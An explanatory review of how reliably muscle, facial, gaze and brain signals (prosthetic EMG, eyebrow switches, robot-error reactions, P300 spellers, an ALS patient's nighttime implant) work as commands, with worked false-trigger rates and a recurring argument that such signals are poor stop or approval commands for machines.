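Users of muscle-controlled prosthetic hands experience false triggers. These hands usually have one electrode over the muscles that bend the wrist, which closes the hand, and another over the muscles that straighten it, which opens the hand. In *Addressing unpredictability may be the key to improving performance*, Chadwell, Kenney and colleagues (2021) tested 20 people with their own prostheses. The participants moved the arm between 45 degrees above horizontal and 45 degrees below without trying to operate the hand, and the researchers counted how often it opened or closed.

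In one condition, an elastic bandage held the electrodes firmly against the skin and the hand lay on a table. With this nearly ideal contact, there were 11 unwanted activations in 480 arm movements, seven of them in two people. In the other conditions, participants wore their normal socket, the rigid shell that holds the prosthesis and its electrodes against the arm, and for half of the movements the hand also carried a 500-gram weight. These conditions produced 56 unwanted activations in 480 movements, about one for every nine movements. At this rate, someone who raised or lowered the arm 100 times an hour would have about 12 unwanted activations in that hour, compared with about two with the bandage. Everyday movements may cause fewer, since the researchers chose these two positions because they tend to disturb the contact between electrode and skin.

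The sockets also made intended commands less reliable. When a light signalled participants to open or close the hand, they succeeded in 769 of 800 attempts with the bandage and 693 of 800 with the socket. Failures included slow responses, movements in the wrong direction and no response. One person could close the hand with the arm lowered only by pressing the socket against their arm with the other hand. Poor contact therefore increases both false triggers and misses, so changing the threshold cannot make up for it.

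Chadwell and colleagues then asked participants to pick up a cylinder, turn it on its side and put it into a tube. People whose hands activated more often without intent took longer and succeeded less often. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.63 with the time taken and −0.50 with the number of successes. The only two participants who had serious trouble with the task had hands that opened unexpectedly as they turned the cylinder. Skill at holding a muscle signal at a chosen level had little to do with performance. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for their number, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance. If the main pattern holds, a socket that keeps its electrodes in place would help these users more than practice would.

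Participants whose sockets caused more unwanted closing of the prosthetic hand tended to wear it for longer, perhaps because of how it looks. People may therefore keep using an unreliable device for reasons unrelated to control, so developers of an AI system cannot take continued use as evidence that its control signal works.

False activations can also occur when a person sits still. Majeed, Masood and Abdullah (2026), in *MoCap-Referenced Neck–Shoulder sEMG–IMU Decoding for Discrete Assistive Commands*, studied seven commands for people who cannot use their hands, made up of shoulder shrugs, head turns and combinations of the two. Six healthy men aged 18 to 25 wore four sensors on the neck and shoulders that each recorded muscle activity and motion. The researchers later analysed the recordings in quarter-second windows. They compared several combinations of signals and classifiers, and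 included rest as an eighth category to measure how often the decoder classified rest as a command.

When the researchers trained and tested a decoder on the same person, it classified about 96% of signal windows correctly. When they trained it on five people and tested it on the sixth, the best result was 63.8%. The table shows the results for new users with one type of classifier, a linear support vector machine.

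| Signals used | Windows classified correctly | Resting windows mistaken for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activity, with motion used to screen the windows | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| Muscle activity and motion | 62.1% | 19.6% |
| Muscle activity only | 60.5% | 25.6% |
| Motion only | 33.9% | 14.2% |

The most accurate decoder classified rest as a command almost a quarter of the time. Among the five most accurate combinations of signals and classifiers, this rate ranged from 9.8% to 25.6%, so choosing by accuracy alone could produce more than twice as many false activations as necessary. The most accurate decoder also discarded windows of intended movement in which the motion sensors detected too little motion. Its accuracy appears to cover only the remaining windows, in which case commands lost this way would not be counted as errors.

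A new window began every eighth of a second, or 28,800 times an hour. Without smoothing, the lowest of these rates would mean about 2,800 false outputs an hour, and the most accurate decoder would produce about 7,100. The 24.6% rate is an average over six people with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so most of the false activations probably came from one or two of them.

With data from the same people in both training and testing, the best decoders never mistook rest for a command. However, the resting data came from periods when participants sat in a relaxed, neutral posture, and the researchers kept only the stretches with low muscle activity. The decoders might still detect a false command when someone looks over their shoulder or reaches for a drink. Majeed and colleagues also point out that involuntary muscle activity or spasticity could make rest harder to recognise in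 the people for whom such a system is intended.

Their study shows another way tests can overstate a decoder's accuracy. Each window shared half its data with the next. When the researchers split the windows at random into training and test sets, the test set contained near-copies of the training data, and accuracy across all six people was 97.1%. Keeping all the windows from each trial in the same set reduced it to 90.5%. The researchers also filtered each recording both forwards and backwards, which avoids delay but is impossible in live use because the backward pass needs signals the muscles have not yet produced.

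### Rejecting uncertain input

One way to reduce false triggers is confidence-based rejection, in which the decoder issues no command unless its confidence in the best-matching gesture reaches a set level. Yang and colleagues set this level at 0.75 and treat anything less certain as rest. If the confidence is an accurate probability that the person intends the gesture, the right level follows from the cost rule for thresholds. With F as the cost of a false trigger and M as the cost of a miss, the decoder should issue a command when:

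confidence > F ÷ (F + M)

A level of 0.75 is therefore appropriate if an unwanted robot movement is three times as bad as a missed command. The wristband's live test used 0.5, which is appropriate if the two errors are equally bad. For an irreversible approval, where a false trigger might be 1,000 times as bad as a miss, the level would be 0.999.

A designer can also train the decoder to favor missing an intended movement over making an unintended one. One of Hariri and colleagues' uncalibrated decoders was penalized four times as heavily for moving the cursor during rest as for missing an intended movement. Participants hit 70.8% of targets with it, compared with 65.1% for the same network without the extra penalty. With only 16 participants and several such comparisons, the improvement could be due to chance. Hariri and colleagues do not report how often either decoder moved the cursor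 during rest.

Yang and colleagues measured how much smoothing reduces false positives. The decoder for the user's left arm distinguished four gestures and rest, and the right-arm decoder distinguished two gestures and rest. In the second week, the user followed cues to make gestures while the decoders ran live. Without smoothing, the false-positive rate averaged 4.2% on the left and 8.3% on the right. Smoothing, which averaged the scores and took a majority vote, reduced these rates to 0.1% and 0.5%. On recorded gestures, the same smoothing raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would barely have noticed the benefit.

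Even the lower rates might not be low enough for an approval signal. If they apply to individual predictions, which the decoder makes 25 times a second, 0.1% amounts to 90 false outputs an hour and 0.5% to 450, though a single brief disturbance would often produce several of them. The measurements also come from sessions in which the user followed cues, so the rates could be quite different when the user is watching television or asleep.

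Voting reduces false positives less than it would if errors were independent. If each prediction had an independent 4.2% chance of being a false positive, at least 6 of 11 would be false positives in only about two of every million votes. With voting alone, the measured false-positive rate on the left arm was 0.3%, more than 1,000 times higher. Some of the gap comes from variation between days, and clusters of false predictions probably add to it.

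The price of rejection is missed commands. Yang and colleagues do not report how many intended gestures their system rejected, but the voting rule gives an idea of what would happen as a signal weakened. Suppose that, while the user makes a gesture, a certain share of predictions are both correct and confident enough to count. If these predictions were independent, the chance that at least 6 of 11 would agree is:

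| Predictions that are correct and confident | Chance that one vote registers the gesture |
|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 8% |

A drop from 90% to 70%, perhaps because a sleeve has slipped, would cause few problems. A further drop to 40% would make three out of four votes fail. The user could hold the gesture longer to get more votes, but might have had little warning that the signal was deteriorating. In practice, predictions are not independent and the decline would be less abrupt. Still, a system that relies on rejection should show users its confidence level, so that they can adjust the sensor before commands stop working. Yang and colleagues' screen displays the gesture currently detected on each hand, so the user can at least see when the system misses a gesture.

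Reducing the number of gestures can achieve some of the same safety, but it leaves the user with fewer commands. During the first week of the home trial, the user's right-arm decoder distinguished four gestures and rest with an average accuracy of 76.6%. The researchers then removed the two gestures it classified least consistently, and accuracy in the second week averaged 98.0%. With the remaining gestures, the user completed eight different household tasks that week, including fetching a drink from the kitchen and photographing an aquarium. Across the whole study, tasks took between about two and twelve and a half minutes.

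Yang and colleagues describe unintended movements during active control as rare and usually small, but they do not give a count. The robot's arm and wrist touched the user's torso after a control error, without causing injury. A researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot with a button on its head if necessary, and the motors cut out when they met too much resistance. The trial shows that one person could do useful work with muscle signals at home, but it does not show that those signals were reliable enough to be the only means of stopping the robot.

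Whether rejecting uncertain predictions makes stopping safer depends on how the person gives the stop command. Yang and colleagues' robot moves only while the user holds a gesture, so a rejected prediction counts towards stopping it. If the signal deteriorates, the robot tends to stand still. The jaw-controlled wheelchair keeps moving until the rider clenches again, so if its decoder rejected uncertain clenches, a weak signal would leave the chair moving. Missing such a stop command might be 1,000 times as bad as triggering it falsely. Minimizing expected harm would then require a confidence of only about 0.001, so the decoder should accept almost anything that looks even slightly like a clench.

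## Facial expressions and spontaneous reactions

People can raise an eyebrow or blink on purpose instead of pressing a switch. These deliberate signals have the same difficulties as any other muscle signal. Software can also infer from spontaneous expressions that people have noticed an error or disapprove of something, but people don't intend these expressions as commands.

### Deliberate facial switches

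*The design and testing of a novel mechanomyogram-driven switch* (Alves and Chau, 2010) describes a switch that people with severe disabilities can operate by raising their eyebrows slightly. Muscles vibrate when they contract, and a small microphone strapped to the forehead picks up the vibration. The user first spends 30 seconds blinking, talking, smiling and moving their head. The software then sets its thresholds above the vibrations recorded in that time.

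Ten able-bodied people and one with a spinal cord injury tested the switch. A new number appeared every two seconds, and participants raised their eyebrows whenever it was a 1, which happened a quarter of the time. The switch registered 99.7% of the intended movements and stayed off for 99.9% of the other numbers. The individual results correspond to three misses in 1,100 attempts and two false triggers in 3,300 other numbers.

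Those idle slots total about 1.8 hours, so two false triggers is a rate of 1.1 an hour. In the test, 1,097 of the 1,099 registered commands were intended. Someone who used the same switch to stop a machine twice in a 16-hour day would have about 17 false stops as well as the two real ones.

The rate of false triggers is probably higher in everyday use. Participants could blink, talk and sway in their chairs during the test, but they had to do so without moving their eyebrows. In ordinary conversation, people raise their eyebrows when they are surprised or ask a question, and the sensor picks up the same muscle movement. Participants were also concentrating on a task, and the researchers had adjusted each person's threshold until that person managed ten correct activations in a row. Even so, participants reported that fluttering eyelids and involuntary changes of expression sometimes set off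 the switch. Alves and Chau do not report how many false triggers occurred during the hour of practice that followed the test.

The design also limits what the switch could safely control. The microphone detects only the start of a contraction, because the vibration fades even if the user keeps their eyebrows raised. The switch therefore could not control a machine that runs only while the user holds the signal. The software disables the switch for half a second after it detects the sensor moving against the skin. This prevents false triggers when somebody adjusts the strap, but if the strap slipped as a user jerked their head back in alarm, they would briefly be unable to use the switch to stop a machine.

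Blinks are harder still to use, because everyone blinks involuntarily many times a minute. A blink switch has to rely on something rarer, such as a long blink or several in quick succession. Facial muscle tension can also confirm a choice the person has made by other means, as in the jaw-controlled wheelchair.

### Action units

Software that interprets spontaneous expressions usually starts by breaking them into movements. The Facial Action Coding System numbers the visible movements that facial muscles can produce, which it calls action units. Unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brows and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. The codes describe only what the face does, so unit 4 can appear in an angry scowl or when somebody squints at small print.

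Trained observers originally coded action units by hand, but programs now estimate them from video. OpenFace, a widely used program, detects whether each of 18 units is present in a frame and rates the strength of 17 of them. A classifier then learns from labelled recordings which movements, or changes in movement, tend to accompany a robot's errors.

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) gave a robot arm a classifier that repeatedly judged whether a change in a person's expression looked like a response to an error. The robot helped people assemble a bench and pack objects into boxes. It paused if the classifier detected such a response for more than half of a four-second window and the robot was moving or had moved in the last three seconds. It then asked, for example, whether everything was going to plan. If the person said there was a problem,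 the robot apologised and corrected its mistake. If they said all was well, the software temporarily raised its threshold. The robot also responded to spoken remarks that suggested an error, and people could report errors directly at any time.

Fourteen people worked with this robot and another 14 with one that waited for spoken reports. The robot that watched for reactions detected errors sooner, after an average of 9.0 seconds instead of 11.2 in the assembly task and 4.8 instead of 6.7 in the packing task. It detected every error that participants said they had noticed. About 23% of its detections during assembly and 46% during packing came from facial expressions, and the rest from speech. Some of the errors that people reported aloud might have shown on their faces a moment later, so these shares do not measure how many errors the robot could have detected from faces alone.

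False alarms occurred, but Stiber and colleagues do not say how many. Participants generally liked the robot's questions and took them as a sign that it was paying attention. But each of them used the robot for less than an hour, and they might lose patience over a working week. The delays also matter, because a robot that reacts after nine seconds can still take back the wrong pipe but cannot undo a collision.

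### The ERR@HRI competitions

The ERR@HRI competitions test how well software detects robot errors from the reactions of people who were not in its training data. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Annotators marked 414 errors in which the system departed from its design, for example by interrupting the user or failing to reply, and 224 times when the user cut in to correct the system. Competitors received data on facial action units, head movements, voice and what was said.

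The organisers supplied a fairly simple classifier as a baseline for competitors to beat. It detected 39.5% of the system errors in the test recordings, with 163 false positives, and 29.0% of the user corrections, with 97 false positives. The test recordings covered 20 of the 101 sessions. If those were of average length, they lasted about 3.1 hours in total, and the baseline produced about 52 false positives an hour for system errors and 31 for user corrections.

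The organisers ranked entries by F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The baseline had an F1 score of 0.24 for system errors and 0.13 for user corrections. The reported figures imply that about 17% of its alarms for system errors and about 8% of its alarms for user corrections were genuine. The paper also gives an F1 score of 0.29 for user corrections, but only 0.13 fits the other figures. When the organisers instead scored each three-second window separately, the baseline was right about user corrections in 97% of windows. But only about 3% of windows contained a correction, so a program that never detected anything would have done about as well. Two teams beat the baseline, though Cao and colleagues do not give the teams' scores.

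The next competition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used webcam videos of people's faces. One dataset shows 45 people watching short films, most of which depict a robot or a person failing at something. Competitors' software had to detect from a viewer's face whether the film contained a failure. The organisers scored entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for films with a failure and films without one. Their baseline scored 0.502, while a program that always answered "failure" would have scored about 0.46.

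The other dataset shows 29 people watching films that stop before the outcome. The viewers predicted whether each situation would end well or badly, and the software had to work out their prediction from about two seconds of video. The baseline reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.564, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect classification. Three teams entered the competition and each beat a baseline in at least one task, but Parreira and colleagues do not report by how much.

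Better sensors or models may well improve on these baseline results. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), a camera worn on the neck recorded people's faces from below the chin. A classifier using these recordings detected robot errors better than standard methods, and worked especially well for people whose reactions were already in its training data. A supervisor who used the same system every day could supply such data.

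*The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), which introduced the recordings of 45 people, describes cases in which a viewer's reaction would be a poor guide for any learning algorithm. It also notes that reactions differ between people, and that the same person reacts differently to different films. Some viewers, however, react before a predictable failure happens, such as when a robot sways before falling. These reactions would be a valuable early warning if software could recognise them reliably.

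### Detecting failures from gaze

People's eyes may react even when their faces do not. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) recorded the gaze of 26 people as they solved puzzles with a robot (*Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*). The robot made one deliberate mistake per puzzle. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece or put a piece in the wrong place, paused, and then corrected itself.

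The researchers first gave their classifiers recordings already divided into normal actions and failures. With five seconds of gaze data from each failure, the classifiers were correct about 90% of the time for freezes and 80% for misplaced pieces. They caught about 94% of the freezes and 90% of the misplaced pieces. Each participant supplied 12 normal actions and two failures of each kind. If the test data kept those proportions, the classifiers mistook about one normal action in nine for a freeze, and more than one in five for a misplaced piece.

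A robot in use gets no signal marking the start of a failure, so Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested the classifiers on short windows of gaze data, moving forward one second at a time. On these windows, the most accurate classifier was right only about 60% of the time. Another caught more failures, but its overall accuracy was below 50%. The researchers give no false-alarm rate. If the most accurate classifier misclassified normal windows at its overall error rate of about 40%, a robot that checked once a second would produce about 1,440 false alarms an hour before any smoothing.

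### Reactions in everyday settings

Laboratory participants usually watch the robot because they have little else to do. For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues instead left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people who used it, alone or in groups. The users reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of the robot's 43 errors. But they also reacted when the robot worked properly, when friends said something funny and when somebody walked past, so a detector cannot treat every reaction as a sign of an error.

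| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The two columns cover different lengths of time. An interaction lasted more than five minutes on average, while the initial reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds, so smiles may still have been more frequent per minute around errors. But a smile by itself is weak evidence of an error, because most interactions contain one for other reasons. Shock and grimaces were much more specific to errors, but a detector that relied on grimaces would have missed about four errors in five.

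The first reaction came an average of 19 seconds after a person could have recognised the error, though the delay varied widely. Participants used their phones in 38% of interactions. Returning users sometimes reacted because an expected error did not happen, and one remarked that the robot had worked this time. Some people also mistook deliberate behaviour, such as the robot's firm grip on the cups, for an error. Software that tracks where a person is looking and what the robot has just done could rule out some of these reactions, but it would have to interpret much more than facial expressions.

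People may notice an error in conversation without visibly reacting. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, analysed 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each utterance, participants pressed a button to indicate whether it had been a mistake. The button presses recorded the participants' own judgements, whereas many earlier studies relied on outside observers or assumed that people noticed every planned error.

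The best of the researchers' video models had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. When they trained the same type of model on short clips of obviously confused people, it reached 0.78. This type of model could evidently learn to recognise confusion, but the people talking to the robot rarely displayed it so clearly. The first model's poor performance might also be partly due to the software that selected moments for it to analyse. In a small check, that software found only 61% of the moments a person had marked as important.

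Human observers did not have this limitation, but they did little better. Seventeen people watched 20 complete exchanges without sound and judged whether each contained a mistake. They were right 56% of the time on average, whereas answering "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time. They also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Sound would probably have helped, and filmed participants who could report an error by pressing a button may have felt less need to show it. But people who supervise AI systems usually have buttons too, so their faces may be just as uninformative.

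### The dispute over expression and emotion

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether facial expressions reveal inner states. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes classic evidence that they do. Researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. Americans recognised the intended emotions with high accuracy, and people in Papua New Guinea recognised expressions posed by Americans. Many scientists concluded that anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness have universal facial signals. But the people in these experiments were posing, so the results show what they thought an emotion looked like, not how often they make that face when they feel it.

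In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence and found that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same facial movements can accompany different emotions or no emotion. A decoder that detects anger from scowls would therefore miss people who are angry but not scowling, and would trigger falsely when people scowl for other reasons.

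Defenders of common expressions replied that the theory being tested, in which six fixed expressions match six emotions, was too simple. Even if that theory is wrong, faces may carry a lot of information. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen and colleagues argue that people express dozens of kinds of emotion through combinations of face, voice and body. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) supports this view with 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan. Its machine-learning analysis identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences, despite large differences between individuals.

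Other recent studies favour the sceptics. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which people who felt an emotion showed the expected expression in about 22% of cases.

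*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024), a study of competitive tennis, partly supports both sides. More intense feelings made a visible expression more likely. Yet across 309 won points, both observers saw a positive expression only 31% of the time, and neither saw one in half the cases. After lost points, both saw a negative expression 57% of the time.

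The remaining disagreement matters less for controlling a machine than it might seem, because both sides accept that expressions are related to feelings and that the relationship varies between people. Even a real pattern across tens of thousands of videos can be too weak to justify acting on one person's frown.

### Why a reaction is not a stop command

Software that treats a grimace as a stop command has to assume that the grimace is about the machine, that it signals disapproval, and that the person wants the machine to stop. Better face tracking does not help with any of these assumptions. People helped the coffee robot by hand after 44% of its errors. They had clearly noticed that something was wrong, but they were trying to help it finish. Brain responses to errors and expressions used as training feedback have the same limitation.

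The robot arm's response to the expression, pausing to ask a question, was sensible because it left the decision to the person's answer. This approach only works if false alarms are fairly rare. The 2025 competition's baseline had an estimated 52 false alarms an hour, which would make a robot pause needlessly about every 70 seconds.

A system cannot rely on a frown to mean "stop", and it has even less reason to treat a calm face as approval. The people who talked to the recipe robot marked more than a quarter of its exchanges as mistaken, but observers watching their faces could not tell which ones.

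## Brain signals

People who cannot move any muscle reliably may still be able to give commands through a brain interface. As with faces, the signal can be deliberate, such as an attempt to move a finger, or spontaneous, such as the brain's response to a robot's mistake. Silent speech can be either, because people often talk to themselves without meaning to be heard.

### Brain switches

A brain switch is a detector that stays off until the user deliberately produces a particular brain signal. In 2000, Mason and Birch introduced a design that detects finger movements. When someone flexes a finger, the voltage over the brain's movement areas changes slowly, at frequencies below 4 hertz. Sixteen times a second, a later version compares the signals from six pairs of electrodes with a template of this change, and it turns on when the match is close enough.

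*Brain-computer interface design for asynchronous control applications* says that early results from a brain-controlled switch included too many errors for most practical uses. After several improvements, the switch had an average activation rate of 73% with 2% false positives, according to *Brain interface research for asynchronous control applications* (Borisoff, Mason and Birch, 2006). If the 2% applies to each decision, as it does in related papers on the switch, a switch making 16 decisions a second would produce about 1,150 false outputs an hour, or about one every three seconds.

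The switch could detect more movements, but only by producing even more false outputs. According to *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface*, one version detected almost all movements at a false-positive rate of 5%. At 16 decisions a second, that is four false outputs every five seconds.

*Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface* tested a design combining three kinds of movement-related brain activity. Blinks mostly disturb low frequencies and muscle tension mostly high ones, so a single disturbance is unlikely to affect all three in the same way. Four able-bodied people flexed a finger when prompted. For idle data, they spent two-minute sessions counting how often a ball bounced off the edge of a screen. The system made eight decisions a second.

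| Test data | Movements detected | False-positive rate | False outputs per idle hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five sessions, without large eye movements | 56.2% | 0.1% | 29–43 |
| First five sessions, with large eye movements | 51.8% | 0.4% | 115 |
| Later session, with all data included | 48.8% | 0.8% | 230 |

The first row has a range because the published percentage is rounded. A rate of exactly 0.1% would mean 29 false outputs an hour, but the paper's figure of 1.2 per 100 seconds works out to 43 an hour.

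Nearly all of the increase in the later session came from one participant, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 1.8%. This person had very few false positives while counting bounces but many during the pauses between finger movements. The researchers suspect the cause was that they had not included such pauses in the training data. If so, a decoder can fail on a kind of idle time it wasn't trained on, even if it lasts only a few seconds and comes from the same experiment.

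### Trading speed for fewer false triggers

Other brain interfaces show the user flashing symbols and collect evidence until they can make a selection. Zhang, Guan and Wang (2008), in *Asynchronous P300-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, used the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 to 600 milliseconds after a rare event that the person is watching for. Nine buttons flash in random order, with each round taking 0.9 seconds. A button's flashes should produce a P300 only if the user is attending to it, so if no button produces one, the user is probably idle. The program combines evidence from at least three rounds and selects a button when the probability that the user is attending to one exceeds a threshold.

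To calculate this probability, the researchers assumed that the user was equally likely to be giving a command or idle. They point out that the right assumption depends on the application, and for a stop command that someone gives twice a day, the assumed probability of a command would have to be far lower.

Four healthy men tested the system live. While they read aloud or rested with their eyes closed, it made 0.71 false selections a minute, or about 43 an hour. That rate is based on only about 11 to 16 minutes per man, and none of them was watching the flashing buttons at the time. Entering a correct digit took about 13 seconds on average, including corrections.

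Zhang and colleagues also propose a lock that opens only when the user selects a dedicated button twice. They calculate that the lock would open by accident about once in 100 hours if there were one false selection a minute, spread evenly over nine buttons. The calculation assumes that the two false selections are independent, and the researchers did not measure how often the lock opened by accident.

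Nagel and Spüler (2019), in *Asynchronous non-invasive high-speed BCI speller with robust non-control state detection*, achieved a lower rate with an on-screen keyboard. Each key flickers between black and white in its own random pattern, and looking at a key produces a matching pattern in the EEG. The program continuously compares the EEG with all the patterns and selects a key when the match is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers set the threshold for each of the ten participants, partly from a two-minute recording in which the participant looked away from the screen.

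Selecting one of 32 keys took 2.6 seconds on average and was correct 99.3% of the time. The system made three false selections in a combined 40 minutes of idle time across all ten people, or 4.5 an hour. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12 an hour. The idle periods also left out the important case of someone looking at a key without wanting to select it. Participants only closed their eyes, looked away from the keys or had the monitor covered.

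The researchers then calculated what would have happened with a threshold chosen for typing speed. The average selection would have taken 1.9 seconds instead of 2.6, but there would have been 14.4 false selections a minute, 192 times as many as with the stricter threshold. Nagel and Spüler suggest using a strict threshold while the user is idle and a more lenient one once typing has begun, so that only the first selection is slow.

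### A brain switch at night

An implanted interface has produced far less than one false trigger an hour, though it takes much longer to respond. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) describes its use by a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. She could not speak or move her limbs, and she breathed with a ventilator. In 2015, surgeons placed strips of electrodes on the surface of her brain, including over the area that controls the right hand. A transmitter under her collarbone sent the signals to a computer.

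During the day, she clicked by briefly trying to tap the fingers of her right hand. If she kept trying for more than 7.6 seconds, the system registered an escape command. This either woke the computer from standby or opened a window from which she could leave a menu or call a caregiver.

She also needed to be able to call for help at night, so the researchers recorded her brain signals on 17 nights, for a total of 86.2 hours. She was not using the interface on those nights, so any command detected would be unintended. On these recordings, the daytime decoder produced 245 false clicks an hour, or about one every 15 seconds, and 13 false escape commands an hour, or about one every five minutes. Errors occurred on all 17 nights.

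The decoder had been highly accurate during the day, but the researchers could not calculate a daytime false-trigger rate for comparison because nobody had logged which daytime commands were intended. Later recordings from 209 days and the nights that followed showed that the brain signals used for control were stronger and more variable at night. The reason is unclear, but Leinders and colleagues suggest that sleep stages, daytime naps and caregivers moving the participant may all have contributed.

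#### The replacement

Medical tape kept her eyes closed at night to stop them drying out, so the new command could not depend on a screen. Instead, she timed it by her ventilator, which took four seconds per breath at its usual setting. To call a caregiver, she tried to move her hand during one breath, rested during the next, and repeated this for about a minute and a half.

When an attempted movement ends, brain activity at around 20 hertz rebounds. The system registered an event when this activity stayed above a threshold for two seconds, and it required about a dozen events spaced 6 to 10 seconds apart. This range allowed for small timing errors and changes in ventilator speed. Before turning on the night mode, she or a caregiver started a 30-second calibration, and she often made a test call right afterwards.

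Such rebounds can occur spontaneously, but they are unlikely to keep the right rhythm for that long. Suppose a rebound appears by chance in 30% of the time slots and she succeeds in producing one 95% of the time when she tries, with each slot independent of the others. A run of 11 would happen by accident in about 2 in a million sequences, but she would complete only 57% of her calls. If the rule allowed one missing rebound, as Leinders and colleagues' system did, she would complete 90% of them, while the chance of an accidental call would rise to about 50 in a million.

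In research sessions, the system detected 13 of 14 test calls. It made no false calls on 86.2 hours of night recordings, but the researchers had tuned it on those same recordings. Even if the recordings had been new, the true rate could still have been as high as about one false call every 29 hours under the 3 ÷ T rule. Her use of the system at home provides better evidence.

#### Results at home

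She used the interface on 494 nights between September 2020 and October 2022, and caregivers logged its performance on 337 of those nights. Whenever the interface called the caregivers, they asked her whether she had meant to call. In the morning, they asked whether any of her attempts to call had failed.

| What happened | Share of logged nights |
|---|---|
| No errors | 79% |
| At least one successful call | 58% |
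| At least one missed call | 15% |
| At least one false call | 8% |

The categories overlap because a night could include both successful calls and errors. The 79% also includes the 33% of all nights when she made no attempt to call and the system stayed silent. Of the other nights, about 69% were free of errors.

Nights with successful calls had an average of 2.3 successful calls, and nights with missed calls had an average of 2.4 missed calls. That is about 450 successful calls and 120 missed ones, so the system detected roughly four in five attempts. If each night with a false call had only one, there were about 27 false calls, and about 94% of the calls that reached a caregiver were intended. Assuming eight-hour nights, that is one false call per 100 hours. The daytime decoder would have produced 1,300 false escape commands in the same time.

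In April 2021, the researchers shortened the required sequence from 12 cycles to 11 to reduce missed calls, and two weeks later they shortened it to 10. After two false calls the next night, they went back to 11 because she preferred fewer false calls to fewer missed ones. One bad night is weak evidence about the 10-cycle setting, but her preference is understandable, because a false call woke both her and a caregiver, while she could usually try again after a missed one. However, a missed call could leave her in discomfort or pain, and trying again took another minute and a half.

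Leinders and colleagues report that she found the delay acceptable, particularly because she had no other way to call at night. She mostly used the system to request care, such as medication or having her lungs cleared. The same delay would make the signal too slow for stopping a moving machine.

As her disease made it harder for her to communicate, caregivers could no longer find out whether she had intended a call, and they stopped keeping the log in April 2022. She asked to keep using the system and did so until October, when she, her caregivers and the researchers agreed to stop because both the system and her communication had become unreliable. The published error rates therefore leave out the final months, when performance was probably worse. They also come from one person, and the rhythm and thresholds would probably need adjusting for anyone else.

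### Error-related potentials

Unlike the night-time command, which required 90 seconds of deliberate effort, an error-related potential occurs without effort when a person notices a mistake. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes an experiment in which a robot arm unexpectedly stopped and rose while people were steering it. On average, the voltage near the top of the head peaked about a third of a second after the error and dipped at about half a second. Averaging recordings of many errors makes this pattern clear, but a decoder has to recognise it in a single noisy recording.

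The response also depends on how often errors happen. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* notes that earlier research strongly suggests errors must be infrequent to produce a clear response. Its researchers therefore fixed a spelling program's error rate at 20%, while letting participants believe that their brain signals controlled it. The decoder distinguished errors from correct selections with about 70% accuracy. The effect of error frequency complicates supervision because frequent errors may produce weaker responses, while false detections can easily outnumber correct ones when errors are rare.

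The brain's response to an error is easier to detect if the designer knows when the person might notice the error. A spelling program displays each letter at a known time, so the decoder only has to classify a fixed stretch of EEG after each letter. According to *Feel Your Reach*, research on brain interfaces began with separate actions of this kind and later moved on to continuous tasks. Some recent work still relies on known timing. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses error-related potentials as a reward for a learning robot and trains its decoder on two-second recordings aligned with the moment of feedback.

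A continuously moving robot can make a mistake at any time, so a decoder has to check continuously. Lopes-Dias and colleagues' decoder examined a new window every 18 milliseconds, or about 200,000 an hour. To reduce false detections, it required two consecutive windows to exceed a threshold set for each participant.

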